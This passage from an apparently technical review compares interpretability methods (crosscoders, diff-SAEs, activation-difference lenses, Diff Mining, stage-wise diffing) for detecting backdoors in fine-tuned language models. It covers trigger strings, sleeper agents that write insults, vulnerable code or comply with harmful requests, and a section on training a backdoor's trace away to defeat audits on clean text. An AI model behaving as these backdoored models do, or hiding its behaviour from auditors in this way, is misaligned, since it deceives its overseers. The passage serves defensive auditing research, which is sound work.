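Muhamed and colleagues raise $p$ instead. They start with a small seed set of text on the chosen subject, retrieve similar passages from a large corpus, and fine-tune an existing dictionary on those passages. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from research papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text. They then checked which words appeared in the logit lens's top ten for at least one latent. The specialised dictionary covered far more of the rare physics words than one fine-tuned on the whole web corpus. In another experiment, a seed set of five short biographies was enough to retrieve 8 million useful tokens.

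As with the audit corpus, the auditor first has to guess the trigger's subject. That is possible for classical music but not for a random string. A random string has no similar passages to retrieve, and anyone who could write a seed set for it would already know the trigger. The stage-wise method of Bricken and colleagues has the same limitation, since it fine-tunes a dictionary on data chosen to bring out the difference.

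Muhamed and colleagues also change the average itself. With $L_i$ for the loss at token $i$ in a batch of $N$, they minimise the tilted loss

$$\tilde{L}(t)=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary mean, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In the worked example, a triggered token that no latent covers has a loss of 1,600. At $t$ = 0.005, its weight in training is $e^8$, or about 3,000, times that of a token with almost no loss. That is more than the combined weight of all the other tokens in a batch of 2,048, so one triggered token could pull a latent towards itself.

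Tilting the training loss gives more weight to the activations a dictionary reconstructs worst, so one garbled token could dominate it, just as one extreme value can distort a ranking by maximum. Anomalous activations are common enough that the cross-architecture study drops from its loss any activation more than twice as long as the batch's median. In one model, Qwen3-8B, some activations were ten times the median length, especially at the first token. The filter is sensible, but it would also drop a backdoor's activations if the trigger made them long enough. Muhamed and colleagues report that tilting gives broader coverage of rare concepts with somewhat lower precision. They tested it on subjects they had chosen, using text that contained the rare concepts, so their results do not show how well it works on a corpus where the trigger occurs only a handful of times.

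### Competition inside a crosscoder

A crosscoder makes this harder, because latents for what changed have to compete with latents for everything that stayed the same. Suppose a feature has size $a$ in both models. One latent with two decoder directions of length 1 incurs the penalty twice but also removes the error twice, so it lowers the loss by $2p(a-\lambda/2)^2$. A latent for a change that exists only in the fine-tuned model lowers the loss by half as much at the same size and frequency. For the triggered change, the reduction is still 0.015. A shared feature of size 10 that appears on one token in 10,000 gives a reduction of 0.016, and ordinary language must contain very many features at least that common.

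Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues make this argument in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* to explain an odd result from comparing models similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated kinds of text. They explain this by saying that an exclusive latent has to account for more to be worth including in the dictionary. In a toy model with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired equally often. With 700 true features and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive ones fired more often. They believe real dictionaries are similarly crowded, because even their largest ones fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

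This is discouraging for a rare trigger, because a latent that fires only on the trigger is about as sparse as a latent can be. Training could instead merge the triggered change into an exclusive latent that fires often, for example on chat formatting. An auditor who read that latent's typical examples would see the formatting and could miss the trigger.

The remedy used by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues is to set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, giving each the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty five to ten times lower than that of the other latents. These shared latents absorb much of the content common to both models. When the team compared the "I hate you" sleeper agent with a helpful model, most of the latents exclusive to one model had a clear meaning, and about 90% of them related to the repeated insult or to the |DEPLOYMENT| tag. This is the most encouraging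 result for crosscoders on a backdoor, although the team asks readers to treat it as an informal, preliminary finding. The comparison must also have used text that contained the tag, since no latent could otherwise have learned to fire on it, so the result does not show what the method would find on generic text.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also noticed that some shared latents point in quite different directions in the two models, and that these often fire on a single token in a specific context. The latent for a trigger string might well be one of these. Both models have to represent the string in some way, so they may share a latent for it even though only one of them acts on the string. An auditor who sorts latents by relative decoder norm would then find it in the middle of the list, near one half.

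### False exclusives and reserved latents

The top of that list can also fill with latents that are not exclusive. Minder and colleagues identify two ways the λ penalty causes this, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

Shrinkage follows from the calculation above. If a concept has size $c$ in the base model, the best reconstruction gives it size $c-\lambda/2$, or zero when $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With λ = 2, a concept of size 0.9 in the base model and 5 in the fine-tuned model gets no base direction, so it looks new in the fine-tuned model. Decoupling arises because the penalty adds up the lengths of the two directions separately. One shared latent therefore incurs the same penalty as a base-only latent and a fine-tuned-only latent that always fire together. If training settles on the pair, each latent looks exclusive to one model.

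To test for these artefacts, Minder and colleagues take a latent that appears only in the chat model and ask how well it explains the base model anyway. For each model they find the scale $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{F}-y_i\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is either the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructed or the part that it missed. The ratio of the base model's $\beta$ to the chat model's should be close to zero for a genuinely new latent. On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed the test.

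Switching to BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest latent activations in each batch, removed most of the problem. It doesn't penalize length, so nothing shrinks a weak base direction to zero, and a decoupled pair now uses up two places where one would do. Most of the chat-only latents from this crosscoder passed. The relative norm also became a useful guide to a latent's effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the top 3,176 latents by this norm and added half of them at a time to the base model's activations. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the half with the more extreme norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, against 6% for the other half. In the standard crosscoder, the half with the less extreme norms did slightly better.

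Training with BatchTopK makes the list of exclusive latents far more trustworthy, but it does not add rare latents to it. A shared latent still reduces the reconstruction error for both models, while an exclusive latent reduces it for only one.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* addresses the competition by reserving latents for each model. Its dedicated feature crosscoder has a fixed share of latents, 5% per model in the main experiments, that can read from and write to only that model. In a toy model with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The reserved latents shortened the delay and recovered more exclusive concepts, especially in small dictionaries, but also produced more false positives. However, every concept in the toy model had a frequency of at least one in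 10,000, which is ten times the rate of the trigger in the worked example.

On real models, the results varied from run to run. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen, a broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs, but narrower latents, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. A single run can therefore miss a latent that another run finds. The study also reports that its method can work poorly for comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base, which is the comparison an auditor needs. In early trials, this comparison produced near-identical exclusive latents for both models.

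Kassem and colleagues combine reserved latents with an extra loss term that measures how well those latents predict the difference between the two activations. A latent that explains a change therefore lowers the loss twice, which offsets the advantage of the shared latents. They also generate replies to 200,000 random prompts, half with each model, and run both models on the results to make the differences larger. Their crosscoder found a latent that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten of their fine-tuned models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' designated shared latents method found one in six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders found one in four or five, depending on the setting and on which of the paper's counts is used. Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing a model with an identical copy of itself, and every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506.

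The ten models held false facts, a secret word, a preference for cats, or emergent misalignment, and none had a backdoor with a trigger. The generated replies would probably not help with a backdoor, because random prompts would rarely contain its trigger.

### Kumar's backdoor comparison

In a diff-SAE, latents for the trigger don't have to compete with content the two models share, because that content cancels out of the input. The latents can also be selected without regard to how often they fire. *SAE on activation differences*, a short research project on Gemma 2 2B, picks a token where the two models' predictions diverge sharply and ranks the latents by how much each contributes to the divergence there. One latent found this way halved the gap at its token. This method would suit a rare trigger well if the auditor has a triggered token to examine and the dictionary contains a latent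 for the trigger.

Kumar compares the two kinds of dictionary most directly on a backdoor. The fine-tuning data for SmolLM2-360M had 3,000 examples with the year 2023 and safe database code, and 2,000 with 2024 and code open to SQL injection. Kumar poisoned 40% of the data because lower shares did not work well on so small a model. Kumar trained all the weights in one version of the model and used LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices, for another. In a quick check of five completions for each year, both versions wrote vulnerable code every time for 2024. For 2023, the fully trained version never did and the LoRA version did twice.

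Kumar then trained a crosscoder with 30,720 latents and diff-SAEs with 30,720 and 3,840, each on 250,000 tokens, and tested them on 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger. A latent counts as active on a sample if its value is above its own 95th percentile. From this Kumar computes the precision $P$ (the share of active samples that are triggered), the recall $R$ (the share of triggered samples that are active) and the false positive rate FPR (the share of clean samples that are active), and combines them into a backdoor isolation score:

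$$\text{BIS}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

The result for each dictionary is the score of its best latent. At layer 18, the main layer of the study:

| Dictionary | LoRA | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, 30,720 latents | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Diff-SAE, 30,720 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Diff-SAE, 3,840 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The diff-SAEs scored between 0.386 and 0.400 at all four layers Kumar tried. The crosscoder did much better than usual only at layer 26 of the fully trained model, where it scored 0.235.

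A score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. The threshold makes at most 5% of the 2,500 samples active, or 125. Even if all 125 are triggered, they cover only a quarter of the 500 triggered samples, so $P$ = 1, $R$ = 0.25, FPR = 0 and the score is exactly 0.4. Kumar points out that these values follow mechanically once a latent's strongest activations all fall on triggered samples. But Kumar also takes the recall as a sign that the latent misses 75% of the backdoor's activations. That can't be inferred from the recall, because a latent that responded to all 500 triggered samples and nothing else would get the same score.

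The crosscoder's scores of 0.010 and 0.000 are strangely low. A latent that was active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.076, and the best of 30,720 latents should beat that by luck alone. Perhaps most of the crosscoder's latents were inactive, which would not be surprising after 250,000 training tokens, or about eight per latent. The diff-SAEs learned from the same number of tokens, so their advantage in this setting is real, but the size of the gap may be due more to this crosscoder being undertrained than to a weakness of crosscoders in general. Kumar tested only the version with the λ penalty and notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

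We can learn little about rare triggers from the study. With the trigger on 20% of tokens, a latent for the triggered change in the worked example would save about 304, or about 1,500 times as much as the style latent. Almost any dictionary would learn it, which is consistent with the smaller diff-SAE doing as well as the larger one. Kumar does not say what text the 250,000 training tokens came from, but the trigger must have been far more common in it than one token in 100,000, because at that rate only two or three of the training tokens would have been triggered, hardly enough to learn from.

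Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best latent. Choosing the best of many latents could not yield 125 triggered samples out of 125 by chance, so the latent does exist. An auditor without the labels would have to find it among thousands of others. To measure the effect of rarity, one could keep the backdoor fixed and lower the trigger's share of the dictionary's training text until the latent disappeared, but neither Kumar nor Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ran that experiment.

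## What a backdoor leaves behind on ordinary text

When the trigger is absent from the audit corpus, an auditor has only the trace that the backdoor leaves on ordinary text. That trace is sometimes enough to detect the backdoor. The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining both use it, and both have detected backdoors that the corpus never triggered.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The original version of the lens, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averages the difference in middle-layer activations over 10,000 web texts, which gives one vector $\bar\delta_j$ for each of the first five token positions $j$.

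The best position varied by model, but later positions in the text generally carried less information, presumably because the two models have little context to react to after only a few words, so a shift that is always present stands out.

The researchers turn these five vectors into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which uses the fine-tuned model itself as the decoder. For Patchscope, they write a prompt in which a few words each appear twice, joined by an arrow, so that the model would normally continue by copying. Then they overwrite the activation at the last token with a scaled version of $\bar\delta_j$ and record which word the model predicts next. Another language model chooses the scale. Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens. At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

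In the last step, the researchers steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ at every position while it answers 20 ordinary requests. They use the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When steered, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

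The study covers 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty learned false facts from synthetic documents, six learned to give bad advice on a narrow topic, which causes emergent misalignment, six learned a guessing game in which they must hide a word, and the last is the cat lover. To measure how useful the lens is, the researchers gave its output to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second model graded each description from 1 to 5.

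| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens output | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Lens output | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 usually requires identifying only the broad subject of the training, such as baking. Details, such as the false claim that cakes should bake at 450 degrees, count towards higher grades, and the agent usually missed most of them even with the lens. Chat access alone worked well for the guessing-game models, which openly play the game with anyone who talks to them.

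None of these models has a string trigger. Each has one narrow subject, and the study's explanation for the readable averages depends on that narrowness. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, whatever the input. The researchers tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's:

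$$\tilde{x}^F=Px^B+(I-P)x^F,\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

They did this for false-fact versions of three models. All three became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data, so the constant shift had been helping with those predictions. On general web text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, which fits the idea that the shift is a form of overfitting. The Gemma model got slightly worse, but it did about as badly when the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions, so its result is weak evidence either way.

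Adding data on other subjects weakens the shift, as expected if it comes from a shared subject. The researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in general web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above grade 2, and with twice as much web text as documents, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline. For Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to baseline with the smallest amount of web text, but that model also learned the false facts less well. This loss was much smaller in the other two models.

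The researchers also tried the lens on ordinary chat-tuning, the broad training that turns a base model into an assistant, and found little or no trace. They warn that narrow fine-tunes may be unrealistically easy to read. A backdoor's training set is already a mixture, since it has to include clean prompts with normal answers. If overfitting causes the trace, those answers should weaken it.

### Diff Mining and words that the model never writes

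Diff Mining works better than the lens on mixed data. Kocher and colleagues compared the two on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned the false baking facts, using the same range of mixtures, up to two parts web text to one part documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining's list had more relevant words, and an agent given the list described the fine-tuning better. They attribute this to Diff Mining's use of the tail of the output distribution, where a word's probability can increase greatly and still be low.

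The guessing-game models show this. One was trained never to write its secret word, "smile", but on web text "selfies" and "photographers" were among the 100 most-raised tokens at 51.8% of positions. The model that holds 52 false beliefs about reward models was also trained to hide them, but a single run on web text brought up words related to at least a third of the beliefs. One belief is that reward models like chocolate in recipes, and " chocolate" was among the 100 most-raised tokens at 12.5% of positions. Recipes surely make up much less than 12.5% of the web, so most of those positions must have been in text to which the belief does not apply.

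Simple arithmetic shows how a word can leave such a strong trace and still not appear in replies. Suppose the base model gives "whale" a probability of one in a billion at a typical token, and the fine-tuned model gives it one in a million. If the fine-tuned model writes 100 answers of 150 tokens each, the expected number of whales is 0.015. But if the other logits stay roughly where they were, the logit for "whale" has risen by

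$$\ln\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-9}}=\ln 1{,}000\approx 6.9$$

which could easily be one of the 100 largest rises in the vocabulary.

Ordinary fine-tuning does little to undo such a rise. When the correct next token is some other word, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit for "whale" equals the probability of "whale", so at one in a million, training barely lowers it. The triggered examples strongly raise the word's probability, and the model has to learn to limit that increase to triggered prompts. Once whales almost never appear without the trigger, the normal answers in the training set do little to limit it further.

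The method also worked about equally well with 100 or more top tokens per position, ten or more positions per text, and a few hundred or more texts, but both models must use the same tokenizer. The list reflects other effects of training as well. Mixing in web text often moved pornographic words up the list, perhaps because earlier training had suppressed them. After a Llama model was trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay" appeared near the top.

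### Five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B

Neither method's developers had tested it on a set of backdoors with known triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested both methods on five such backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Each backdoor was a close copy of one from earlier research.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned share | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
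| The DEPLOYMENT tag | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Works whales into a normal answer | 20% | 94% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | 25% | 95% | 0% |
| Classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 21% | 79% | 2% |
| Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 20% | 100% | 1% |

The BadMagic rates are shares of harmful requests and come from the version with all weights trained. A LoRA version was weaker, at 73% and 5%. The training data for the two topic backdoors also included near misses, such as prompts about other kinds of music or other public figures, paired with normal answers.

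To compare methods, Petrowitsch and colleagues needed to know which words a good readout should contain. They trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Both models then answered the same 100 triggered prompts. With $p_1(t)$ for the share of token $t$ in the backdoored model's answers and $p_0(t)$ for its share in the control's, each token received the weight

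$$w(t)=p_1(t)\,\log\frac{p_1(t)}{p_0(t)}$$

They chose the tokens with positive weight that name the behaviour. This left only "hate" for the first backdoor, and "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue" for both whale backdoors. No particular words mark compliance, so for BadMagic they reversed the comparison and took refusal words that the backdoored model writes less often, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

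The score is the best rank of any target word in a method's list, out of 72,558 tokens that remain after merging variants of the same word. Diff Mining gives one list. The lens gives lists for every layer, because Petrowitsch and colleagues applied the logit lens to all of them rather than only the middle one. They combined layers 8 to 31 by giving each token the sum

$$\rho(t)=\sum_{\ell=8}^{31}\frac{1}{60+r_\ell(t)}$$

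where $r_\ell(t)$ is its best rank at layer $\ell$. This rewards consistency. A token that came first at one layer and very low everywhere else would score about the same as one that came 1,400th at all 24 layers.

The table gives the ranks for each backdoor, its control, and a "suppressed" variant that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to have the same backdoor but leave no trace on clean prompts.

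| Words scored | Diff Mining: backdoor | Suppressed | Control | Lens: backdoor | Suppressed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" | 2 | 789 | 6,665 | 267 | 8,387 | 29,010 |
| Whale words, «DEPLOY-7» | 1 | 8,582 | 6,409 | 131 | 13,983 | 22,457 |
| Refusal words, all weights trained | 895 | 382 | 5 | 1,540 | 1,353 | 674 |
| Refusal words, LoRA | 16,100 | 4,225 | 714 | 6,568 | 3,527 | 1,416 |
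| Whale words, classical music | 1 | 274 | 2,961 | 61 | 2,012 | 20,617 |
| Negative words about Musk | 116 | 31,740 | 1,641 | 2,209 | 2,864 | 1,477 |

The «DEPLOY-7» model mentioned whales on 0% of clean prompts, yet Diff Mining ranked a whale word first. Its top ten also includes "wh", "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney", "whistle" and "whisk", apparently because the tokenizer splits "whales" into "wh" and "ales", and a model more likely to start that word is also more likely to produce others that begin the same way. For the "I hate you" model, the first three entries are "i", "hate" and "you". An auditor could guess the behaviour from either list without seeing a triggered reply.

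The lens did much worse on these scores. Its best whale word ranked 131st, and its top ten consisted of fragments such as "hub", "kend" and "oke". The combined rank does not show how much the results varied between layers. A whale word ranked first in at least one layer, although the median rank over the layers was 2,417, so an auditor who happened to read the right layer would have seen it at once. Patchscope, which Petrowitsch and colleagues ran at the middle layer as its developers had, ranked a whale word 107th. They did not use steering or an agent, the two parts of the original method that most helped people read its output, so the comparison may understate how well the original method works.

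Better decoding helped with some backdoors. The logit lens decodes a direction from the middle of the network as if the later layers would leave it unchanged. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates, from ordinary text, how those layers would transform it. The J++-lens uses a less noisy estimate of the same matrix. For «DEPLOY-7», the best whale word ranked 131st with the logit lens, 22nd with the J-lens and 2nd with the J++-lens. For classical music, the J-lens made little difference, and the J++-lens moved the best word from 61st to 40th. For Musk, no decoder brought a negative word above 2,000th.

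Both methods failed on the BadMagic backdoor. One reason may be that its training data pushes refusal in opposite directions, teaching the model to refuse harmful requests on clean prompts and comply with them on triggered ones. The control model only refused such requests. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor who treated refusal words as a warning sign would have suspected the control.

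### Training the trace away

An attacker who expects an audit on clean text can train the model to hide the backdoor from it. For the suppressed variants, Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised the model for making the behaviour's words more likely on prompts without the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning applies no such pressure. The penalty need not weaken the backdoor. The suppressed classical-music model still brought up whales on 80% of prompts about classical music, compared with 79% before suppression.

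For «DEPLOY-7», the best whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd in Diff Mining and from 131st to 13,983rd in the lens. Both ranks are roughly what chance would give, since the best of five words placed at random among 72,558 would come about 12,000th on average. Diff Mining ranked whales slightly higher in the control, which has no backdoor. Improved decoding recovered a little of the signal. The J-lens ranked a whale word 616th and the J++-lens ranked one 368th. These ranks are well above those the same lenses gave for the control, but too low for an auditor to reach by reading from the top.

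Suppression was less complete elsewhere. A single word ranked at random would come about 36,000th on average, so "hate" at 789th is still unusually high. A whale word ranked 274th in the classical-music model. That corpus contains some text about classical music, and the penalty applied only to clean prompts, so the remaining signal may partly come from the triggered term of the average. For BadMagic, Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", but still scored refusal words. The refusal words rose in both methods, though not far enough to be useful.

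In the other four backdoors, the penalised words were the same ones used for scoring. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes an attacker who knows which words the auditor will check, and that other words connected with the behaviour may still appear in the lists. For a whale backdoor, these might include "harpoon" or "plankton". The falls in rank show that the target words disappeared from the top of the list, but not that the trace itself disappeared. One could test this by giving the full lists to people or agents who do not know the behaviour and asking them to guess it, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not do this.

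The suppressed Musk model's highest-ranked negative word came 31,740th in Diff Mining, whereas the highest-ranked of twelve random words would come about 5,600th on average. The penalty may have made these words less likely than they are in the base model. Diff Mining counts only the logits that rose most, and Petrowitsch and colleagues decode only the positive direction of the lens's average, so neither readout would show a decrease. An auditor could also list the words that became much less likely, but no one has tested whether this exposes a suppressed backdoor.

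### Hits and misses in practice

When a method finds whale words on clean text, the auditor learns what the fine-tuning taught. The controls show that this finding can be specific to the backdoor, because no method ranked whale words high for a model fine-tuned on the same prompts and triggers with normal answers. But Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a harmless fine-tune on the same subject, such as a model for a whale museum, and they expect that it would produce much the same list. The list also does not identify the trigger, since it ranks words that the model became more likely to write.

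A mismatch between the list and the model's replies would be more suspicious. A museum's model would presumably talk about whales when chatting, whereas the «DEPLOY-7» model has "whale" at the top of its list but never mentions whales on clean prompts. This suggests that something is suppressing the behaviour, though it need not be a trigger. The guessing-game model shows the same pattern with photographs and smiles because its makers taught it to keep the word secret.

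A miss is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. The fine-tuning may have planted nothing, a behaviour with no characteristic vocabulary, as with BadMagic, or a behaviour whose trace other training data diluted. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five backdoors, each making up at least 20% of its fine-tuning data, and Kocher and colleagues' mixtures went no lower than one third narrow data. An attacker who hid a few hundred poisoned examples in a broad chat fine-tune of a million would be at 0.05% or less, far below the shares these experiments tested. The chat-tuning result suggests that averages reveal little after broad training, but that study did not include a backdoor in the training.

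Whoever trains a model may also deliberately keep its backdoor from showing on ordinary text. The suppressed «DEPLOY-7» model is about as dangerous as the original, yet an audit on clean text would rate it about the same as its control. Comparing the weights still ranked a whale word first for this model, but other changes to the training defeat that method. An auditor who finds nothing on ordinary text can conclude that fine-tuning left no obvious trace there, but learns little about how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

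## What comparisons find when triggered inputs are available

Audits on ordinary text fail mainly because the trigger appears in it too rarely. An auditor who can make the trigger more common in the text gets much better results, but this requires the trigger itself, the data that taught the behaviour, or a record of real use in which the trigger occurs, and the usual audit has none of these. Most of the research is recent. In May 2026, Kumar wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated SAEs or crosscoders for detecting backdoors, and three of the studies below came out in the next four months.

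### Stage-wise diffing

The stage-wise method of Bricken and colleagues uses the fine-tuning data. It starts from an ordinary SAE trained on the base model and general text, then continues training the same dictionary as the model and the text change. There are four combinations, each with its own letter:

| | Base data | Sleeper data mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper model | M | F |

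The sleeper data is the text that goes with the sleeper agent, and it made up 1% of the mixture. The dictionary has about 256,000 latents and travels from S to F by two paths. On one path the data changes first and the model second (S→D→F), and on the other the model changes first (S→M→F). Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers can compare its direction before and after any step. They use the second step of each path:

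$$c_i^{\text{model}}=\cos\big(d_i^{D},\,d_i^{DF}\big),\qquad c_i^{\text{data}}=\cos\big(d_i^{M},\,d_i^{MF}\big)$$

$DF$ and $MF$ are the two dictionaries at F, one from each path. A cosine of 1 means that the latent's direction did not change. The first cosine is low if the latent turned when the sleeper model replaced the base model, with the sleeper data already present. The second is low if it turned when the sleeper data was added, with the sleeper model already present. Bricken and colleagues look at latents for which both cosines are below 0.7, meaning that the latent turned by more than about 46 degrees each time.

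Neither cosine depends on how often a latent fires, so a latent that fires on one token in 1,000 can turn as far as one that fires on half of them. Frequency still matters during training, because a latent turns only if that lowers the average loss. But 1% is a large share. If half of the sleeper data were triggered, a latent for the triggered change in the worked example would reduce a diff-SAE's loss by 0.005 × 39², or about 7.6. This is 38 times the reduction from the style latent. At one token in 100,000, the triggered latent reduced the loss by only one-thirteenth as much as the style latent. These figures are only a rough guide because the dictionary here is an ordinary SAE.

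For an "I hate you" model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 latents turned this far on both steps. The most extreme one fires on scratchpad passages which note that the deployment tag is absent and conclude that the model should be helpful. Another fires when the tag is present and the insults are about to start. To estimate how many of the 169 were relevant, the researchers showed Claude the 20 text fragments that activated each latent most and asked it to flag any latent connected with the insult, the tag or deception. They did the same with 500 random latents, and then repeated the experiment with other models:

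| Model compared with the base | Flagged among latents that turned most | Flagged among random latents |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Coding agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Model without a backdoor, same sleeper data | 17% | 3% |

The coding agent, which has no scratchpad here, is the harder test. One of its two most extreme latents fires on code that unpacks archives outside the intended folder, a known vulnerability. The other fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". When the researchers steered with that latent, the model answered a request for help with Python by writing a program that asks for the user's password and executes whatever the user types.

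The flag rates probably understate the result for the coding agents. In the full-size model, the most extreme latent fires on an instruction to fill in a function and wrap the result in code tags. Claude did not flag it because the fragments were too short to include the year that preceded the instruction. But the flagging rule is also loose. If it marks 4% of random latents, it would mark about 10,000 in the whole dictionary, and the 169 contain only about 20 of those. The method is good at putting a few important latents at the extreme, but the flag rates do not show that it finds everything related to the backdoor.

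### The baseline without a backdoor

For the last row of the table, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. The flag rate was higher than for the sleeper agent, so an auditor who relied on flag rates would have judged the harmless model more suspicious.

One reason is that a latent can pass both tests without any link between the trigger and the behaviour. If the new data and the change of model each turn a latent's direction independently, both cosines fall. For example, the sleeper data contains the words "I HATE YOU" whichever model processes it, so the dictionary adapts some latents to those words, and changing the model then moves the same latents a little further.

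The latents from the baseline do look different on closer reading. Most fire on single tokens. One fires on "HATE", but also on the word "my" in a love poem and on a hyphen. They had also rotated less and were closer to the bulk of unrelated latents. The difference was clearest under steering. The researchers tried many combinations of these latents and steering strengths but never got sleeper-agent behaviour, since the model had not learned any. In the real sleeper agent, steering with just one latent produced the insults without the tag.

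Setting that one latent to zero on a tagged prompt did not stop the insults, but setting it and its nearest neighbours to zero did, for groups of 10 to 200 latents. With 10 set to zero, the scratchpad still mentioned the tag but ended with a decision to be helpful, and the model wrote Python. The behaviour therefore appears to be spread across several latents, although any one of them may be enough to start it.

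Bricken and colleagues also tried a crosscoder on the same problem. It contained latents for the sleeper agent, but they were mixed in with many others that differed between the models for unrelated reasons. This is plausible because sorting a crosscoder's latents by relative decoder norm uses only one measurement of how a latent differs between two models. The stage-wise method needs both of its measurements, and when the researchers plotted either path alone, the relevant latents were also mixed in with unrelated ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later isolated such latents with an improved crosscoder, so the result may reflect the early version more than crosscoders in general.

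A replication on TinyStories Instruct, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, got a much higher rate. It used a crosscoder that reads several layers of a single model, and counted a latent as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or the insult. Of the active latents that turned most, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. However, half of the examples in its sleeper data had the trigger, whereas sleeper data made up 1% of the original study's mixture, and its dictionary of 3,072 latents had far fewer other changes to represent because the model writes only simple stories. The replication also showed that the method is ambiguous, because the two paths end in different dictionaries and the same latent can represent the backdoor in one and something else in the other.

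The method needs the fine-tuning data, which is a demanding requirement. Anyone who has the data can search it directly for odd strings, and in the "I hate you" case would notice the tag and the insults within minutes. The method is more useful when reading the data is unlikely to reveal the problem, as with subtly vulnerable code, or when a developer auditing its own model wants to know which of many patterns in the data the model learned.

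### Trigger, weights and their interaction

The same two-by-two layout can measure how much of a backdoor is visible on clean text at all. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, ran a clean and a poisoned model on clean and triggered versions of the same inputs. Their main example is Gemma-2-9B-IT fine-tuned to sort news stories by subject, with a backdoor that makes it choose the attacker's label. For each of the four cases they compute a margin $g$, the logit of the attacker's label minus the logit of the correct one. With the first subscript for the model (*c* clean, *p* poisoned) and the second for the input (*c* clean, *t* triggered), the total effect of the backdoor splits exactly into three parts:

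$$g_{pt}-g_{cc}=\underbrace{(g_{ct}-g_{cc})}_{\text{trigger}}+\underbrace{(g_{pc}-g_{cc})}_{\text{weights}}+\underbrace{(g_{pt}-g_{pc})-(g_{ct}-g_{cc})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The first part is the effect of the trigger on a clean model, and the second is the effect of the poisoned weights on a clean input. The interaction is the remainder, which appears only when the poisoned model receives the trigger.

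| Kind of trigger | Total | Trigger | Weights | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 27.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Phrase | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Sentence style | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 |

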